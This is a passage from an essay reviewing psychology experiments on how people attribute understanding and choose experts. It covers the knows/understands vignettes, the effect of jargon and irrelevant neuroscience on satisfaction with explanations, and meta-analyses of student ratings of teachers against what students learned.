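| Experiment 4: good to consult on making the X appear | .837 | .873 |
| Experiment 4: could solve a computer problem | .619 | .726 |
| Experiment 4: good to consult on a computer problem | .619 | .716 |

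For the game-show question, ratings of understanding and ratings of knowledge predicted willingness to consult the character equally well. For the computer problem, willingness was more closely related to ratings of understanding than to ratings of knowledge (.735 against .678), and a difference this consistent would rarely arise by chance. So people associate being worth consulting on related problems more closely with understanding than with knowledge.

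However, ratings of both "understands" and "knows" predicted whom participants would recommend to the game-show contestant, who needed a single fact, better than whom they would recommend to the person with the faulty computer. This makes sense, because participants were rating whether the character understood why an X appeared, not whether the character understood computers. In these data, then, deference within a field separates "understands" from "knows", but ratings of understanding were more closely related to deference on the single fact.

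A person can be worth consulting because they can fix a computer themselves or because they can tell others how to do it. In Experiment 4, Wilkenfeld and colleagues gave 47 new participants the same eight stories and asked about performing and advising separately. Averaged over the two, the correlation with usefulness on a computer problem was .72 for understanding and .62 for knowledge. The results hardly differed between performing and advising.

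Participants therefore seem to expect someone who understands to be both skilled and helpful. But the stories gave them no reason to separate the two, since each character's competence consisted largely of what they could say when asked. A better test would include a technician who is skilled at repairs but can't explain them. Without such a character, the experiment does not show whether people would notice that they need to look elsewhere for an explanation.

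### From a correlation to a good choice

These results support part of Hannon's claim. If people had used "understands" only as general praise, or as a grander word for "knows", its special link with computer problems would not have appeared. But the link does not show that people decide whom to consult by judging who understands, because the same participants gave both ratings moments apart and both ratings rise with depth.

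People's choices of whom to consult can correlate more strongly with their judgements of understanding than with their judgements of knowledge, even if they don't consider understanding when choosing. Suppose a participant says that characters at the second level of depth and above know why the X appeared, and that those at the fourth and above understand why. She would consult only those at the sixth and above about a computer problem. If each answer is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, consulting correlates .60 with understanding and only .29 with knowledge. Yet she may have chosen whom to consult only by how much each character knew about computers. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation does not establish what attributions of understanding are for.

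The experiments also leave out the hardest part of choosing a source, which is working out how much someone really knows. A narrator tells participants what each character knows, and they only have to decide whether it amounts to understanding and whether the character is worth consulting. If people could see this clearly how deeply others can explain things, crediting the deepest explainers with understanding would probably lead them to competent sources. But the researchers did not measure the accuracy of anyone's explanations or of participants' judgements about real sources. The computer stories varied how much a character could explain, and no character was trying to sell anything, so the stories cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

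The researchers also excluded about half of the participants (63 of 128 in Experiment 3, and 349 of 702 over all four experiments) because they did not consent, did not finish or got a comprehension question wrong. Ignoring the ratings of people who misread the story is reasonable, but the findings then describe people who carefully followed exact statements of what a character could explain. Listeners rarely get such statements about real experts.

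### Extra credit for breaking a rule

Whether people say that someone understands also depends on things unrelated to how deeply that person understands. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effects. People tended to say that he intentionally harmed the environment if the programme harmed it, but not that he intentionally helped the environment if the programme helped it. Other researchers found the same asymmetry in whether people say that he knew what would happen. Lombrozo and Kevin Uttich argued that the asymmetry depends on whether he breaks a norm, moral or otherwise.

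In *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) asked whether this applies to understanding too. In one of their stories, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and turn the company's Gizmos black, and briefly describes the chemical procedure responsible. Some participants read that the industry's convention is to make Gizmos lighter than navy blue, so black ones break it. Others read that the convention is to make them darker, so black ones follow it. In another story, the programme raises carbon emissions, either beyond an agency's limit or within it.

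Across the 292 participants in this experiment, agreement that the chairman understood why the side effect would occur averaged 5.30 when he broke the norm and 4.66 when he complied, although he had heard the same description of the mechanism in both cases. Ratings of whether a faulty audio recorder had captured the vice-president's words were similar in both cases, so participants were not just agreeing with everything in the stories about norm-breaking.

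Uttich and Lombrozo attribute the asymmetry to a sensible inference. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule must have had a strong enough reason, while someone who follows it may not have thought about it at all, so breaking a rule reveals more about a person's mind. But it mostly reveals what the person cares about, and the rule-breaking chairman is no better able to explain why Gizmos turn black. The extra credit given to rule-breakers would make these ratings slightly less useful for finding an explainer. The effect would be larger where bad explainers break rules more often than good ones, as might happen with healers who defy medical guidelines.

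But when participants said that the chairman understood why his programme would harm the environment, they may have been accusing him rather than recommending him as an explainer. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo did not ask whether anyone would consult him.

Their third experiment, with 382 participants, varied whether the story described the vice-president himself as understanding why the programme would harm the environment. He gave the same description of the mechanism either way. Agreement that he had offered an explanation averaged 5.26 when he understood and 3.50 when he did not. People who already believe that a source understands may therefore be more willing to count what it says as an explanation, in which case the explanation is not an independent check on the source. However, participants were asked only whether he had explained the harm, and such a belief might have less effect on people's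 judgements of whether an explanation is good or true.

Participants also did not fully accept the story's statement that the chairman understood. They rated his understanding at 5.86 if the vice-president understood as well, but at only 4.32 if the vice-president did not. They apparently doubted that a listener can get understanding from a speaker who has none. That doubt is often sensible, but it could lead people to dismiss someone who accurately passes on an expert's explanation.

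### Being right by luck

Someone can also have a correct explanation by accident. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig holds that such a person may understand without knowing, while Grimm thinks that such luck rules out both understanding and knowledge. *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, reports five experiments that put the two philosophers' examples to ordinary people.

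In the first, Becky watches John, a blacksmith, bring his hammer down on a chestnut on a hot anvil. The chestnut explodes, and she concludes that the hammer broke it. John usually plays a game in which he strikes just after the heat has made the chestnut explode. This time he strikes a few milliseconds early, so the hammer does break it. Becky is right, but on almost any other occasion she would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Participants credited her with about as much knowledge and understanding as in an ordinary version without the luck. In a version where she was hallucinating and the hallucination happened to match what was in front of her, the ratings fell to about the middle of the scale. They were lowest when the heat had broken the chestnut and she was wrong.

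The other experiments gave broadly similar results. In one story, Rebecca reads a history book about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, and can then answer any question about it correctly. Participants' ratings of her understanding did not reliably change if most other history books were wrong about the Comanche and she had picked an accurate one by chance. But participants gave her less credit for understanding if the book's author had hallucinated its contents, which happened to be true. In another story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms a man with correct beliefs about almost everything. Participants rated his understanding of Mercury's orbit only slightly lower than that of a man who had learned about it in the usual way.

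Whether ignoring luck is a mistake depends on what the listener will ask next. Someone who wants to know about the Comanche loses nothing by ignoring the hallucinating author, because all of Rebecca's answers are correct. For related questions, however, ignoring this kind of luck makes attributions of understanding less useful. Suppose a friend asks Rebecca to read up on the Apache, and one book in ten on that subject is reliable. She cannot tell which books are reliable, so she has a one in ten chance of picking a good one. Becky is an even worse guide, since she would probably blame the hammer for the next chestnut and be wrong.

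Wilkenfeld and colleagues note that if understanding is tied to trust and deference, we might expect luck to matter more to people when they credit understanding than when they credit knowledge. They found one sign of this. The hallucinating author lowered ratings of how well Rebecca understood the history of Comanche dominance, but did not reliably lower ratings of whether she knew it. When participants rated her knowledge or understanding of *why* the Comanche were dominant, both ratings fell. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would consult or trust her, so some who credited her with understanding might still have hesitated to do so.

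A separate team later found a similar result about understanding. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, recruited 582 people, including philosophers, and kept 448. In one story, Kate, a scientist, tests why a chemical reaction occurred. She happens to pick up the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with, and it correctly indicates that oxygen was the cause. Agreement that she understood why the reaction occurred averaged 5.66, and 5.57 when all the instruments were reliable. A second story about understanding also showed no reliable effect of luck.

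Philosophical expertise may change this, but the evidence is mixed. The 24 participants who rated their expertise in epistemology as high gave less credit for understanding when luck was involved (4.64 against 5.85), while the 61 who rated theirs as moderate gave more (5.58 against 4.65). These groups are too small for us to safely conclude that experts make better judges.

In the luck stories, participants agreed fairly strongly that Kate understood, although her explanation was only that oxygen caused the reaction and they were not told that she could explain how. They also credited Becky with as much understanding as knowledge, although "the hammer hit it" is a shallow explanation. Perhaps they assumed that a scientist could say more about oxygen, and that any adult could say more about hammers. If so, people may insist on depth mainly when they are told that it is missing, and otherwise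 infer it from what they assume about the person. That would be risky with an unfamiliar expert, because a listener may know only the expert's title. Rebecca does not fit this pattern, because participants rated her knowledge higher than her understanding even though she could answer any question about the Comanche.

### Other languages and other ways of asking

All of these experiments used English, and "understand" may not translate well. Fassio and Gao, in *Cross-Linguistic Studies in Epistemology*, describe a group of linguists who look for concepts that every human language can express. These linguists include "know" but consider "understand" specific to English, with no exact equivalent in most languages. Mandarin has one verb, *zhīdào*, for knowing that something is so, and another, *liǎojiě*, which can mean a deeper and more informed knowledge akin to understanding. Japanese has two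 verbs for knowing, *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*. The philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto reports in KAKEN's *2016 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, an entry in a Japanese database of research grants, that English speakers use "know" more like *wakatte-iru*, which translators often render as "understand".

Speakers of other languages presumably also need to find people who can explain things, but they may not use a single word to pick those people out, or may distinguish knowing from understanding differently. The small difference between the two verbs in the keyboard experiments could easily be smaller or larger in another language. The Geography of Philosophy Project studied concepts of wisdom, knowledge and understanding in eight regions, including Morocco, Peru and South Korea. Its leader, Edouard Machery, reports some variation but a surprising amount of agreement in the University of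 Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions*. His examples there concern wise choices and lying, so they do not settle whether people everywhere require depth before they say that someone understands.

Results from vignettes can also depend on how researchers ask the question. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* describes a study of whether people in 17 populations, speaking 14 languages, set a higher standard for knowledge when more is at stake. They did when asked how much evidence a character would need to collect in order to know, but not when told what evidence the character had and asked whether the character knew. The same could be true of understanding. A person who rates a surveyor's understanding generously on a seven-point scale might demand much more evidence of it before paying for the treatment the surveyor recommends.

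The wording of a story can also have unintended effects. Carter and colleagues wrote about Charlie, who learns from a library book how to change a light bulb. Participants agreed more strongly that he knew how to do it when every other copy of the book was a fake with wrong instructions (5.80) than when all the copies were sound (4.93). The researchers found this almost inexplicable, since the other copies don't affect Charlie's skill. Perhaps the contrast with the fakes drew attention to the fact that his instructions were correct. The difference of 0.87, between stories in which Charlie is equally well informed, is larger than the increase in ratings of the chairman's understanding when he broke a norm.

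## Experiments on how people judge explanations they cannot check

In the keyboard stories, a narrator told participants exactly how much each character knew about computers. Outside such stories, listeners have to judge how much a source knows from what the source says, and they often know too little to tell whether it is true. Psychologists study this situation by writing good and bad explanations of the same thing and asking laypeople to rate them. The bad explanations are usually circular and only restate what needs explaining, as in "The wall is damp because moisture has got into it." They also add something that makes an explanation sound better without explaining any more, such as technical terms or a mention of the brain.

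### Sparks from crushed candy

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine online experiments with 6,698 participants. The experiments used five topics, including the light that some hard candy gives off when people crush it. Jargon here means specialists' technical terms that other people may not understand.

The plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". One version added jargon, stating that "charged leptons collide" (leptons are particles such as the electron) and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Another version kept the length the same by replacing plain words with these terms.

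A complete explanation gave each step from cause to effect. For example, crushing the sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that is absorbed and then released as visible light. The researchers also wrote minimal explanations, which gave only part of a mechanism.

Three experiments, each with about 735 participants, tested the circular, minimal and complete explanations separately. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was.

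| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain version | With added jargon | With jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, plain version | With added jargon | With jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

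Changes of 0.10 or less in this table could easily have arisen by chance. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but not the others, and it never made an explanation easier to follow. This differs from the danger Nguyen describes, because participants were more satisfied without finding anything clearer.

Circular explanations with added jargon averaged 3.49, well below the 4.40 for complete explanations in plain words, so participants could still tell the two apart, but not as well as when the circular explanations had no jargon. Assuming the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating of a plain complete explanation would be higher than one of a plain circular explanation about 73% of the time, and higher than one of a circular explanation with jargon about 64% of the time. These estimates are rough because different people rated the complete and circular explanations.

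Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that jargon fills it, which would explain why they like the version with jargon more even though they understand it no better. To test this, they asked 1,014 participants how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon to circular explanations made participants see fewer gaps and raised satisfaction by 0.80. The change in perceived gaps statistically accounted for somewhat more than half of the effect on satisfaction. This is consistent with their proposal but does not prove it, because participants gave both ratings on the same page, and general approval of an explanation could have influenced both.

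The researchers also tested whether jargon made explanations more satisfying by teaching people something. A reader who has never heard of "base excision repair" can still gather that cells repair themselves. They therefore replaced the real terms with invented ones, which should have no effect if jargon works only by teaching. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying with the jargon than without it. So did another 1,012 people who read the explanations as social media posts, with words such as "bensatonicity", though the effect was smaller, at about 0.3 points.

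### What jargon suggests about the speaker

Cruz and Lombrozo also asked participants to rate the expertise of each explanation's source. Jargon raised these ratings for both circular and complete explanations, but more for circular ones. Perceived expertise is not quite the same as perceived understanding, but it is the closest measure in their experiments. The result suggests that jargon raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and probably raises the false-alarm rate more.

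In these experiments, though, jargon could not be a useful sign of expertise, because the researchers had put it into both good and bad explanations. It may be more useful in ordinary life, where experts tend to use their field's terms and other people tend not to, but only until incompetent sources learn them too.

Learning a few terms takes very little effort. In one experiment, participants read circular explanations and then wrote explanations in their own words. Of the explanations written by people who had read jargon, 22% still contained some. A new group of 421 people then rated the explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written by people who had read a plain version, while those that dropped the jargon scored about the same as the plain ones. The people who kept the terms may also have written more carefully, which would account for some of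 the difference, but all they had read about the topic was a sentence that explained nothing.

In the first three experiments, participants also rated how much they would like an expert's advice before deciding whether the explanation was true. Jargon made them want this advice more. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, an earlier report of the same experiments, found this effect at every level of completeness and listed it among the harms of jargon. The 2025 paper calls it arguably beneficial, because laypeople are usually badly placed to judge scientific explanations by themselves.

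The later view seems right, but the question was about getting a second opinion, which is different from deferring to the source of the explanation. People may think more highly of a surveyor who uses technical terms and still want to ask someone else. This would protect a homeowner who actually did so, but the participants only had to say that they would like advice. Plain language also has a risk, since Cruz and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which explanations without jargon made laypeople more confident in their own understanding of the subject.

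### Getting people to notice the gap

If people are satisfied with an explanation because they overlook a gap in it, making them look for the gap should help. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of doing this.

In one experiment, 1,026 participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, tried to answer a further question about the topic, and then rated the explanation again. For example, after reading that scented candles cause bladder cancer, they had to describe the way dangerous chemicals change how cells replicate. Complete explanations contained the answer, but circular ones did not. Among people who read circular explanations, jargon raised satisfaction by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it. Among those who read complete explanations, the question did not reliably change the effect of jargon.

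In the other experiment, 512 participants rated circular explanations, wrote their own, and rated the originals again. Jargon raised the first ratings by about 1.1 points and the second by about 0.5. Writing also made participants more modest about what they had learned. Before writing, they expected other people to rate their explanations about 0.8 points higher if they had read jargon than if they had not, but afterwards the difference was about 0.2.

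Both methods therefore removed roughly half of the effect. Neither experiment included people who simply rated the explanations twice, so some of this reduction might have happened anyway. The researchers had also predicted that jargon would make people overrate their own explanations, but participants underrated them whether or not they had read jargon.

A homeowner could easily try either method. If they can't explain to a friend why groundwater would wet this wall and not the one next to it, they can ask the surveyor. The participants had nobody to ask, so we don't know whether answers would have helped them tell good sources from bad ones.

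### A mention of the brain

Things other than jargon can also make an empty explanation more appealing. People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A good explanation is that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. An empty explanation is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which is circular because it restates the finding.

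In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues published experiments in which people judged explanations of 18 psychological findings. Some explanations included irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans link the curse of knowledge to circuits in the frontal lobe. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when it was added.

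Explanations with added neuroscience were also longer, so people may have rated them higher only because of their length. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) varied neuroscience and length separately and found that each raised ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones, while neuroscience added 0.23 points and greater length added 0.22. If these effects add up, neuroscience and greater length together would raise a bad explanation's score by 0.45 points, more than half the gap between bad and good explanations.

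In a second experiment, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and said which was more satisfying, or that they were equal.

| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Participants chose the good explanation |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% of the time |
| Neither | 63.5% of the time |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% of the time |

The last figure is better than it looks, because someone choosing at random among the three possible answers would pick the good explanation only a third of the time, and participants who called the two explanations equal did not prefer the bad one. The drop also came mainly from the undergraduates. Participants did well when both explanations contained neuroscience, which suggests that the risk is greatest when only the worse source can use impressive vocabulary.

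Participants also wrote down a reason for each choice. In 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain, they treated the brain information as a strength of the explanation. Some participants were not persuaded, and one complained about "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes without explaining what is actually happening". In a third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues found that plain phrases such as "brain scans" worked as well as technical ones such as "fMRI scans". So people may assume that a gap in an explanation has been filled even when they understand every word.

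Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but statistically clear effect of neuroscience among laypeople. In their own study, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones averaged close to zero either way. In this setting, neuroscience mostly made good explanations less appealing. However, results varied a lot between years, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

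Their online study used all 18 findings and 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones explained nothing. The researchers found no reliable sign that experts distinguished good explanations from bad ones better than other people did, and some experts rated circular explanations 2 or 3.

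People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge explanations. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They found the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their views, but judged the same study harshly when it did not. Weisberg and colleagues point out that no participants read a version without neuroscience, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the neuroscience itself added.

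### Lizards, hormones and lower-level science

Neuroscience might make explanations of psychology more appealing because it describes the parts and processes that underlie the mind. If so, chemistry should make explanations of biology more appealing, and physics should do the same for chemistry. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, using six sciences and 259 participants. Some participants read explanations that stayed within one science, while others read explanations that included irrelevant detail from the next more fundamental science. Good explanations again scored much higher than bad ones (1.76 against 0.53), and explanations with the irrelevant detail scored slightly higher than those without it (1.26 against 1.04). When each science was analysed separately, the effect was statistically reliable only for psychology,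 and in social science the explanations with the detail scored lower.

One of their items shows how hard it is to write detail that is irrelevant. Male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby because they are defending their territory. The bad explanation was only that the males are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The researchers added that aggressive behaviour goes with high testosterone. A reader could take this as a hint that the bobbing is aggressive, which is a large part of the right answer. Experts had confirmed that the detail explained nothing, but some participants may have had a good reason to prefer the explanation with it.

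Wanting lower-level detail can also be sensible. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people which methods would help scientists answer questions in five fields. For biology, people mostly chose methods from biology or from chemistry, the next field down. The researchers concluded that laypeople have a fairly accurate idea of how the sciences relate to one another, along with some extra enthusiasm for neuroscience. Someone with this idea will often be right to expect chemistry in an explanation of a biological process, but may not notice when the chemistry doesn't help explain it.

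### Overrating one's own understanding

People who think they understand a subject may also think they can judge what others say about it. But in 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question about each, and read an expert's explanation, rating their understanding again along the way.

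People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Researchers have since found this illusion of understanding in children and experts.

People may overestimate their own understanding partly because the question they are asked is ambiguous. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may rate how well they can use a device when a researcher is asking how well they understand its parts. Similarly, a homeowner who has wiped condensation off the windows every winter could feel well informed about damp without knowing why one wall gets wet.

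*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses people who make the same kind of mistake about a source, believing that it knows more than it does or that its shallow explanation was deep. Rozenblit and Keil did not test this, since their participants rated only their own understanding. But asking a source to explain a mechanism step by step might correct an inflated view of the source, much as writing out the steps corrected participants' views of themselves.

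Other people's knowledge can also make us feel that we understand. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented natural phenomena without explaining them. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not. The effect disappeared when the scientists' explanation was secret. Sloman and Rabb conclude that people do not fully separate what they know from what others in their community know.

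This is a problem for anyone who judges an expert by their own feeling of understanding. A homeowner who already believes that a surveyor understands damp may feel that damp makes more sense for that reason alone. If the homeowner then takes that feeling as proof that the surveyor explained it well, they are treating their original belief as new evidence.

Relying on other people's knowledge is still reasonable in itself. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that jargon may act as a placeholder for something that others understand. A patient who cannot define "autoimmune" can use the word to find the right specialist. This works only if someone understands what the word refers to, which is not the case for "egenacidosis".

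### What people do well

In nearly all of these experiments, participants rated good explanations above bad ones on average. They could do this without training in the subject, because people can tell that "candy gives off light because it is crushed" explains little even if they know nothing about static electricity.

Young children can use the quality of past explanations to choose a source. In an experiment by Kathleen Corriveau and Katelyn Kurkul, children aged three and five listened to one person who gave circular explanations and another who gave noncircular ones. The five-year-olds preferred the noncircular explanations, and the three-year-olds did so when the explanations were short. Both age groups then chose to learn new explanations from the person who had given the noncircular ones.

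Children are less good at choosing a teacher who uses jargon sensibly. In three studies in *Jargon Jinx*, children between six and nine considered who should teach someone to repair an unfamiliar mechanism. They knew that teachers should say what causes what, and they had some sense of who was an expert and who was easy to understand. But when they judged teachers, they did not consider that a student would not understand the jargon. Adults generally know that a good teacher needs more than expertise, though Cruz and Lombrozo's participants showed that adults can be satisfied with jargon they do not understand.

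Adults and children also have some idea of when they need help and who is likely to know about what. Jonathan Kominsky, Anna Zamm and Frank Keil found that adults, and children as young as five, largely agree on how complicated different things are inside, and that these judgements affect when they look for an expert. You can know that a car's gearbox is more complicated than a bicycle's brakes without being able to explain either. A homeowner can use this kind of knowledge to decide to call a surveyor about a damp wall, but not to decide which of two surveyors to believe.

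### Cheap signs and costly ones

A sign of understanding stays useful to listeners only if bad explainers can't easily copy it. Technical terms, extra length and mentions of the brain are all easy to copy. A polished manner, which researchers have studied in lecturers, may be easy to copy too.

A mechanism is harder to give than some other signs of understanding, because the speaker has to say how the cause leads to the effect. People respond to it more than to the easier signs. In the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, good explanations scored 1.23 points higher than bad ones, while irrelevant detail added only 0.22 points.

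But the bad explanations in these experiments were mostly empty, not false. Someone who has no idea why a wall is damp can still give a mechanism by making one up or repeating a common mistake. The surveyor who wrongly blames groundwater can describe the failed waterproof layer, the water rising through the brick and the salts it leaves in the plaster. This explanation is not circular, and the homeowner could retell it without finding a gap. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can often recognise a source that has explained nothing, but very little evidence about whether they can recognise one whose explanation is wrong.

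To test that, researchers would need to compare true explanations with false ones that are equally detailed. They could also let listeners ask questions. A false explanation may become harder to defend as more of its consequences come up, especially if listeners can check some of them. For example, if a wall is damp because water is rising from the ground, it should be wettest near the floor, and a homeowner can check that by touching it.

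## Studies that compare ratings of explainers with what listeners learn

Students usually find out how much they have learned because they sit exams, whereas a homeowner who believes the wrong surveyor may never discover the mistake. Universities have also long asked students to rate their teachers, so researchers can compare these ratings with what the students learned. Exam scores do not directly show whether a teacher's explanations were accurate, but students who hear false or muddled explanations of calculus should do worse in calculus exams.

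The comparison is misleading if students choose their own teachers. If the best students seek out the most popular professors, those professors' classes will do well even if the professors teach badly.

### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids this problem by using the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses. Professors teaching introductory calculus follow the same syllabus and set the same exam. They divide the marking by question, so nobody can favour their own class. Every student must then take further courses that depend on calculus, such as aeronautics, even if they did badly in calculus.

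For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse the students did than their backgrounds and entry scores predicted, first in the calculus course and then in the later ones. They compared both estimates with the professor's average student ratings. The table shows how the estimates changed with each extra rating point, in standard deviations across professors. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely scores are spread.)

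| What students rated | Results in the calculus course | Results in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the instructor's questions and problems | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Instructor's knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

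Students of highly rated professors did better in calculus but worse in later courses. One professor ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for students' results in calculus, but last for their results in later courses. The rating item about the instructor's knowledge is the closest to a judgement of whether the instructor understands the subject. It followed the same pattern as the other items, although its negative link with later results is only weakly reliable.

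The harm to any one student was small. A difference of one standard deviation between professors changed students' scores by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation, so an extra point for knowledge went with later scores about 0.02 lower. The main statistical model implies a correlation of about −.15 between professors' results in calculus and their results later. This is not reliably different from zero, so it is unclear whether professors who did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. In a 2008 version of the study that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, which seems the safer conclusion, as students would not have gained much by seeking out the worst-rated professors.

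Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have coached students for it while others taught the subject more broadly. Alternatively, students who got a poor grade in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case their later results are weak evidence of who explained calculus well.

Professors' experience predicted later results better than their ratings did. Professors with more than three years' teaching at the Academy got results 0.79 standard deviations lower than their colleagues' in the calculus course, but 0.66 higher in later courses. This fits Goldman's advice to look beyond an expert's performance in front of an audience.

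### Ninety-seven comparisons of parallel classes

Most other evidence comes from courses in which several teachers each teach the same material to a different class, and all the classes take the same exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, classes that give their teachers higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

Peter Cohen's 1981 paper *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* combined results from 68 such courses. The average correlation between ratings of the instructor and student achievement was .43, and Cohen concluded that ratings were a valid measure of teaching. In 1989 Kenneth Feldman reported a higher correlation, .56, for ratings of how clear and understandable the teacher was. Universities and guides for new lecturers relied on these figures for decades.

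Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced the high correlations largely to small studies. Some studies compared only five classes, so a correlation had to be very large to be statistically significant. Because journals prefer significant results, the correlations in published small studies tend to be too high. Several of these studies reported correlations above .90. Cohen and Feldman had given a study of five classes as much weight as a study of 75.

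Uttl and colleagues reanalysed the old data and then assembled their own set of 97 studies. The original researchers had adjusted for students' prior ability or preparation in 34 of them.

| Data | Simple average | Weighted by size of study | Studies of 30 or more classes | Corrected for bias in small studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, overall rating of instructor | .43 | .38 | .27 | .27 |
| Feldman, clarity | .56 | .38 | .16 | .11 |
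| All 97 studies, rating of instructor | .28 | .23 | .10 | .12 |
| The 34 that allowed for ability | .25 | .16 | .08 | −.06 |

If ratings and results both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-rated of two teachers also has the class that does better is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between ratings and results. This chance is 64% for Cohen's .43, 54% for the corrected .12, and 50% for a correlation of zero.

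The most trustworthy estimates of the relationship between ratings and learning are all small, but Uttl and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the two are unrelated. The corrected figure for all 97 studies is reliably above zero, and the figure for the 34 better-controlled studies could plausibly be as high as .07.

Defenders of ratings have a better argument than Cohen's average: even a perfect judge of teaching could not predict exam results well if teachers make little difference to them. A rough calculation from Carrell and West's figures suggests that, in a calculus class of 20, differences between professors account for only about 4% of the variation in class averages that remains after allowing for students' backgrounds. The rest comes from differences among students and from whatever else affects a whole class. A perfect rating of these professors would therefore have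 a correlation of only about .21 with class averages. In the later courses, where professors mattered more, it would be about .54. Given these maximums, a correlation of .12 is weaker evidence against ratings than it looks, though ratings with a correlation of zero would still be worthless.

Ratings have uses besides picking the best teacher. Uttl and colleagues object to universities using them to decide whom to hire and promote, but note that nobody disputes their value as feedback to teachers.

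### From clarity to understanding

None of these researchers asked students whether the teacher understood the subject, which is a separate question from how clear the teacher was or how much the students learned.

Still, the choice of item may not matter much. The Academy's six items, including the one about knowledge, gave very similar results. Uttl and colleagues found that a study's correlation for the overall rating was nearly the same as its average across all the items, although some studies had reported only one correlation. If students form a general impression of a teacher and rate every item by it, a question about understanding would probably give similar results. Researchers could test this by adding the question to an existing form.

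A bigger limitation is that all the teachers in these studies were qualified, including those who taught calculus at the Academy. Students who cannot rank thirty competent teachers might still spot an incompetent one. We can therefore learn little from these studies about how often students would mistake someone who doesn't know the subject at all for someone who understands it.

### Fluent lectures and an actor's lecture

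A teacher who sounds impressive may also prepare better, so experimenters can separate the two by having the same person give the same lecture in different ways. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues showed students a 22-minute video of an instructor who spoke either confidently and deliberately or hesitantly and with little engagement. Students predicted their test scores, rated the instructor and took a multiple-choice test immediately, ten minutes later or a day later.

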